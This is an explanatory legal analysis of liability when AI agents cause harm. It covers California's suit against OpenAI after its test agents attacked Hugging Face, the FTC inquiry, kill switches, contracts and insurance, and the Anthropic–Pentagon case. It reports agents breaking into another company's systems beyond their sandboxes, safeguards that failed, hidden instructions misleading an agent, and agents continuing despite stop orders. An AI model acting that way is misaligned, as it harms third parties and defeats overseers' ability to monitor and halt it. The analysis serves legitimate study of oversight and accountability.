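A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety or clean air. A government can ask a court to have the danger removed without first calculating each victim's loss. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous.

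The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by saying that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists the remedies the state wants:

- an injunction and an order to stop the harm;
- disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the conduct;
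- penalties of $2,500 per violation.

The penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach $2.5 billion, although judges have discretion over the amount.

The injunction may matter more to OpenAI, because it could lead to a court supervising how the company isolates and monitors its agents. OpenAI could reply that it has already moved risky tests into stronger sandboxes and built a new monitor, which leaves less for an order to fix. The state argues that the danger continues. It also says it can't tell how many incidents there were, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

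#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

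Other labs, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, have had similar incidents. But citing them as a legal defence would resemble the tug owners' argument that other tugs also lacked radios. It would help OpenAI more to show that its safeguards before July were as good as its competitors'.

AB 316 might stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but its wording leaves some doubt. The law applies when AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and here the plaintiff is the state rather than Hugging Face. In its complaint, the state anticipates this defense and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

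Other governments have combined these legal routes. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 under negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law. The case concerns a chatbot, but a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could also matter for agents.

#### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

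The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles the Hand formula, and it can cover poor safeguards even if the company made no false promises. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use its unfairness power against a hotel group with weak data security. An investigation is not a finding that either AI company broke the law. Private victims can't sue under the FTC Act, so they would need one of the other routes to liability.

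### Should liability depend on carelessness?

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The forklift example shows the difference, if we assume that courts find every breach and compensate victims in full:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stop | Company pays $100,000 a year on average | Company pays $100,000 a year on average |
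| With the stop | Company pays $40,000; victims bear $25,000 | Company pays $65,000; victims bear nothing |

The company buys the stop under either rule. But suppose that using the agent instead of human drivers earns the company $50,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the company makes $10,000 and keeps the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose $15,000, so it goes back to human drivers. The agent's total cost of $65,000 is more than its $50,000 benefit, so strict liability gives the better result here.

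The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence liability encourages people to be careful but doesn't give them enough reason to do less of a risky activity. This matters for agents because a company can start thousands of copies, each with reasonable safeguards and a small remaining risk.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies similar reasoning to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying some AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, as blasting already does. He doubts that negligence is enough when nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, because courts will focus on a few precautions they can identify. He also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have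 been catastrophes, since no company could pay for an actual catastrophe.

Bryan Choi defends the other approach, negligence, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) because it focuses courts on the conduct of the people who build and manage AI systems. A court would ask, for example, why staff kept a test running after an alert. Under strict liability, the company might have to pay regardless of the answer.

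In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott worries that strict liability could discourage the use of machines that are safer than people. If an employer pays for a human driver's accidents only when the driver was careless, but pays for every accident an agent causes, the employer may keep the human driver even when the agent would injure fewer people. Abbott would judge these safer machines under negligence instead. The business groups supporting Tesla make a related complaint when they warn of an "innovation tax".

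Negligence works fairly well for a refund agent or a forklift because the useful precautions are known and a court can estimate their cost. It works less well for tests of agents trained to attack software. OpenAI's July repairs held for only hours, so a court would find it hard to say which further precautions were reasonable. Strict liability seems more suitable there, also because the company running the tests chose to take the risk and was best placed to reduce it. Existing American law might allow it, but courts usually reserve the "abnormally dangerous" category for uncommon activities that threaten physical harm to people or property, and they may not accept that breaking into a computer qualifies.

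Congress could settle part of the question. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the final wording didn't require proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would not have to show that a boundary or kill switch was missing. It would still have to prove its losses, and courts would have to decide which actions were "unintended". A break-in would clearly qualify if the agent's training had made it persistent, but the case is harder if a stranger's hidden instructions misled the agent, because the stranger intended the break-in.

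## Can a kill switch add to legal exposure?

If a company has a kill switch and doesn't use it, it may have to explain why, whereas it seems a company without one could simply say it had no way to stop the agent. Several legal rules partly support this concern, but most of them offer little protection to a company that leaves the switch out.

### The power to stop somebody else's work

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, ties responsibility to control. An employer answers for an employee's mistakes at work largely because it has the right to direct how the employee works. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be an employee, but the business that uses it may still have to answer for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer because the chatbot was a separate entity. *When Your AI Agent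 Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence. The refund shop is in much the same position as the airline, with or without a switch.

Retained control matters more for a company that hires someone else to do the work. Suppose the warehouse pays a contractor to run its forklift agent but keeps a stop button. Under section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a company that keeps control over part of a contractor's work can be liable for physical harm if it uses that control carelessly. According to the official comment, the company must have kept some control over how the contractor does the work, and "a general right to order the work stopped or resumed" isn't enough. So a stop button alone shouldn't make the warehouse liable under this rule, though setting the forklifts' routes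 and speeds might.

California's Supreme Court was even more protective in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). A crane operator died after pulling in the crane's stabilisers to let traffic pass. The state transport department had the authority to forbid this unsafe practice but didn't. The court held that this failure alone didn't make the department liable, because it had not affirmatively contributed to the death. However, the operator was a contractor's employee, and an injured bystander might have a stronger claim.

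Some reformers want liability to depend more on control. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy briefing, proposes moving liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It draws on British law, under which the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally liable for how a self-driving car drives itself. That person can become responsible again after a handover, but only if given adequate time or warning. The same condition would matter for agents, because without it a developer could give the shop a stop button, let the agent issue 40 refunds a minute, and blame the shop for pressing the button too late.

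### Control after the sale in the EU

A European manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The EU's new product liability directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Under the directive, the ability to supply updates counts as control.

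A developer that sells a safe agent for home computers in January can still be liable if its June update makes the agent delete family photographs. A developer can also be liable if it discovers a dangerous flaw after the sale and never supplies a fix.

The definition of control doesn't mention the power to stop a product. A developer that can switch off an agent remotely can usually update it too, so the switch rarely changes the developer's legal position. Removing the switch wouldn't end the developer's control unless the developer also gave up the ability to supply updates, and then it couldn't repair flaws it discovered later.

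### An alert that nobody acted on

In the earlier example, the refund agent went wrong on a Saturday, the alert came 5 minutes later, and the agent stopped after 36 minutes. The log would show that the shop paid 200 refunds before the alert and 1,240 after it. Someone suing over the later refunds could use the log to prove that the shop knew about the problem, and wouldn't need to argue that it should have known. In the United States, evidence that managers knew of a serious danger and carried on can also support punitive damages.

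Failing to use a kill switch could lead to higher damages if courts adopted a proposal in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025). In some medical cases, courts compensate a patient for losing a chance of recovery, even if better care would probably not have changed the outcome. Herbosch suggests a similar approach for AI. If pressing the stop button would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $5 million forklift accident, the usual more-likely-than-not rule might award the victim nothing, while the lost-chance approach would award 40% of $5 million, or $2 million.

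A company can't avoid this problem by not monitoring its agents, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have known, and failing to monitor can itself be careless. Destroying records is worse. Once a company expects a lawsuit in an American federal court, it has to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

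Records can also help the defence. The shop can use its log to prove that the first 200 refunds came before any warning. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep evidence of permissions, approval steps, tests and the settings in place at the time, because this evidence can distinguish a reasonably supervised agent from an unmanaged one. They also describe a proposal by the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay for deciding when courts should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. One of its five factors is whether the agent kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles. An agent that continued after a stop order would fit that description well, so the company would want to show that it had other ways to stop the agent and used them.

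A written rule about who must use the kill switch, and when, makes a timely stop more likely. It also gives a claimant another argument if staff ignore it, so a company shouldn't adopt a 30-minute rule that it can't follow at night or on weekends.

### A switch that doesn't work as promised

In American consumer protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

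The same rule could apply to a vendor that advertises an instant kill switch when the agent's existing credentials keep working for ten minutes after someone uses it, long enough for the agent to issue another 400 refunds. The shop might also sue for breach of warranty. A vendor can reduce this risk by publishing the switch's limits, but a correction deep in the technical documentation may not cure a misleading advertisement.

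Deployers make promises too. If the shop tells its marketplace sellers that a person checks every large refund, but that person approves them all without looking, the sellers have a reason to complain.

These claims arise from how a company describes its kill switch rather than from the switch itself. A company that advertises that its customers "always stay in control" but has no kill switch is more exposed than one that accurately describes a slow switch. Regular drills give a company measured stopping times that it can publish.

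### Cutting off a customer by mistake

Suppose a model provider wrongly suspends the refund shop's account, and the shop loses £10,000 of business. Under the provider's contract, the shop will probably bear most of that loss.

Anthropic's mid-2025 commercial terms let the company suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk, that the customer has broken its usage rules, or that the law prohibits it from providing the service. The terms exclude liability for losses caused by such a suspension and for lost profits, and they cap most other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A shop that pays £200 a month could therefore recover at most £2,400 under the cap, and perhaps nothing. Amazon's standard cloud agreement also allows immediate suspension when a customer's use poses a security risk.

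These protections have limits. Suspending service for a reason the contract doesn't list could still be a breach, and many courts won't apply a liability cap to deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Under British law, a court can also reject an unreasonable exclusion of liability in standard terms. Large customers may negotiate for advance notice or compensation for downtime.

A provider with terms like these, though, faces little risk from customers' claims over an ordinary safety stop. Deployers have more reason to worry about their own obligations, which continue while the agent is off. The shop still owes the customer with the cracked kettle a refund, so it needs an employee who can issue one.

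### A switch added after the accident

A company may hesitate to add a kill switch after an accident because doing so looks like admitting it should have had one before. But under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person generally can't use that step to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective design or the need for a warning.

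A court can still admit the evidence for other purposes. If the shop claims that nobody could have built a fast enough switch, the seller can use the new switch to show that building one was feasible. If a developer denies having any control over the agent, a remote switch it added later might help prove that it did. The evidence can also contradict a witness, such as a manager who testifies that the old system was as safe as possible.

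The rule doesn't exclude evidence of a switch added between two accidents from a lawsuit over the second. Many courts also admit evidence of changes made by someone other than the defendant, so a seller suing the shop might be able to mention the developer's new switch. The rule restricts what claimants can use at trial, but it doesn't stop them from obtaining information about the change beforehand.

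Many courts distinguish the repair from the investigation that led to it. For example, a court might exclude OpenAI's new monitor as proof of fault but admit parts of the analysis behind the company's estimate that the monitor would have warned of the Hugging Face attack earlier. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is in state court, where a similar state rule applies instead. That rule is narrower in one respect, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict product liability claims.

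Despite these gaps, waiting to fix a known fault is usually the worse choice, because a company that leaves the fault in place to avoid creating evidence will find the next accident much harder to explain.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the related question of whether a supplier's influence over its own model can count against it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

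Part of Anthropic's defence was that it had no kill switch. It told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

#### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California issued the first ruling on August 27, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A Pentagon official had told the court on March 17 that the company might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in his next declaration and discussed only the risk from updated models.

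The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She saw no basis for suspecting sabotage by a supplier that had argued openly about its contract. She noted that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The law in the case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on occasions when these had blocked tasks requested by government users. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean only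 "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive needed. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority wasn't persuaded by the lack of a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). He had made a similar point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

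Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words like "sabotage" in the same definition show that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than they seem. They do differ on retaliation, where the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

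#### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the designation under the broader law stands. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

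The case is about who may supply the government, so it doesn't decide who is liable when an agent hurts someone. But it suggests that a developer may not avoid responsibility just by having no switch. Anthropic couldn't shut down the deployed models, and the majority still found that it had too much influence over them. A remote switch held by Anthropic would presumably have strengthened the Pentagon's argument, but a switch held by the customer would not have, since the customer would decide when to use it.

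### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

The standard terms that limit claims over a suspension also limit claims over an agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly pays out £57,600, a cap of one year's fees leaves nearly all of the loss with the shop. Model providers often promise to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but that promise doesn't cover wrongful refunds. Interface says deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. Herbosch thinks developers are generally best placed to prevent harm, but would hold users responsible when they understand the risks and use an agent recklessly.

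A contract can allocate losses more precisely if it sets a deadline for stopping the agent. Suppose the provider promises to halt the agent within one minute of a request. The shop asks at 2:10 pm, but the agent keeps running until 2:36. The contract could make the provider pay for the last 25 minutes. At 40 refunds a minute, that is 1,000 refunds, or £40,000. The shop would bear the loss from its own delay in asking. These terms bind only the companies that agree to them, so an injured outsider can still sue either one.

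Insurance may not cover the liability that remains. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so each business has to check its own. The warehouse might lose its cover for a forklift accident, although it could dispute whether software that steers a forklift counts as *generative* AI. General liability policies often wouldn't cover the shop's wrongful refunds anyway, because lost money usually isn't injury or property damage.

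A kill switch doesn't cancel these exclusions. Verisk's wording makes no exception for well-controlled agents. Specialist insurers pay more attention to safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover for agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes restrictions on unsafe tool calls and plans for handling failures. These requirements are closer to action boundaries and a response plan than to a kill switch.

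Cyber insurance suggests how a stricter requirement might work. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. If an insurer asks whether a business can stop its agent within five minutes, a business that answers "yes" without testing this could lose its cover when it needs to make a claim.

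Under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, an insurer pays the victim promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. Interface suggests a comparable arrangement for agents, which would spare the victim from working out whether the developer or the deployer should have stopped the agent.

### Is it safer to leave the switch out?

The warehouse's figures show how large the added exposure would have to be. Its stop costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. Let X be the extra amount that the warehouse would pay per accident *because* it had a switch, for example in punitive damages for ignoring an alert. If it has to pay for every accident, its average yearly costs are:

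```
without the stop    0.02 × $5,000,000                     =   $100,000
with the stop       $40,000 + 0.005 × ($5,000,000 + X)    =   $65,000 + 0.005 × X
```

Leaving the switch out saves money only if X is more than $7 million, which means the switch would have to more than double the cost of every remaining accident, including those in which staff pressed it promptly. That seems unlikely for a company with a sensible procedure.

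A kill switch can add to legal exposure when the company wouldn't have to pay without one. Suppose the refund agent takes money from sellers whose losses are purely financial and whose contracts exclude liability for those losses. Without a switch, the shop has almost no legal exposure. A switch that staff ignored, or that the shop had described inaccurately, could give the sellers a claim. Leaving it out could therefore be legally safer for the shop, even though it would leave the sellers worse off. A law that required a switch, or made the shop pay for the sellers' losses, would remove that advantage.
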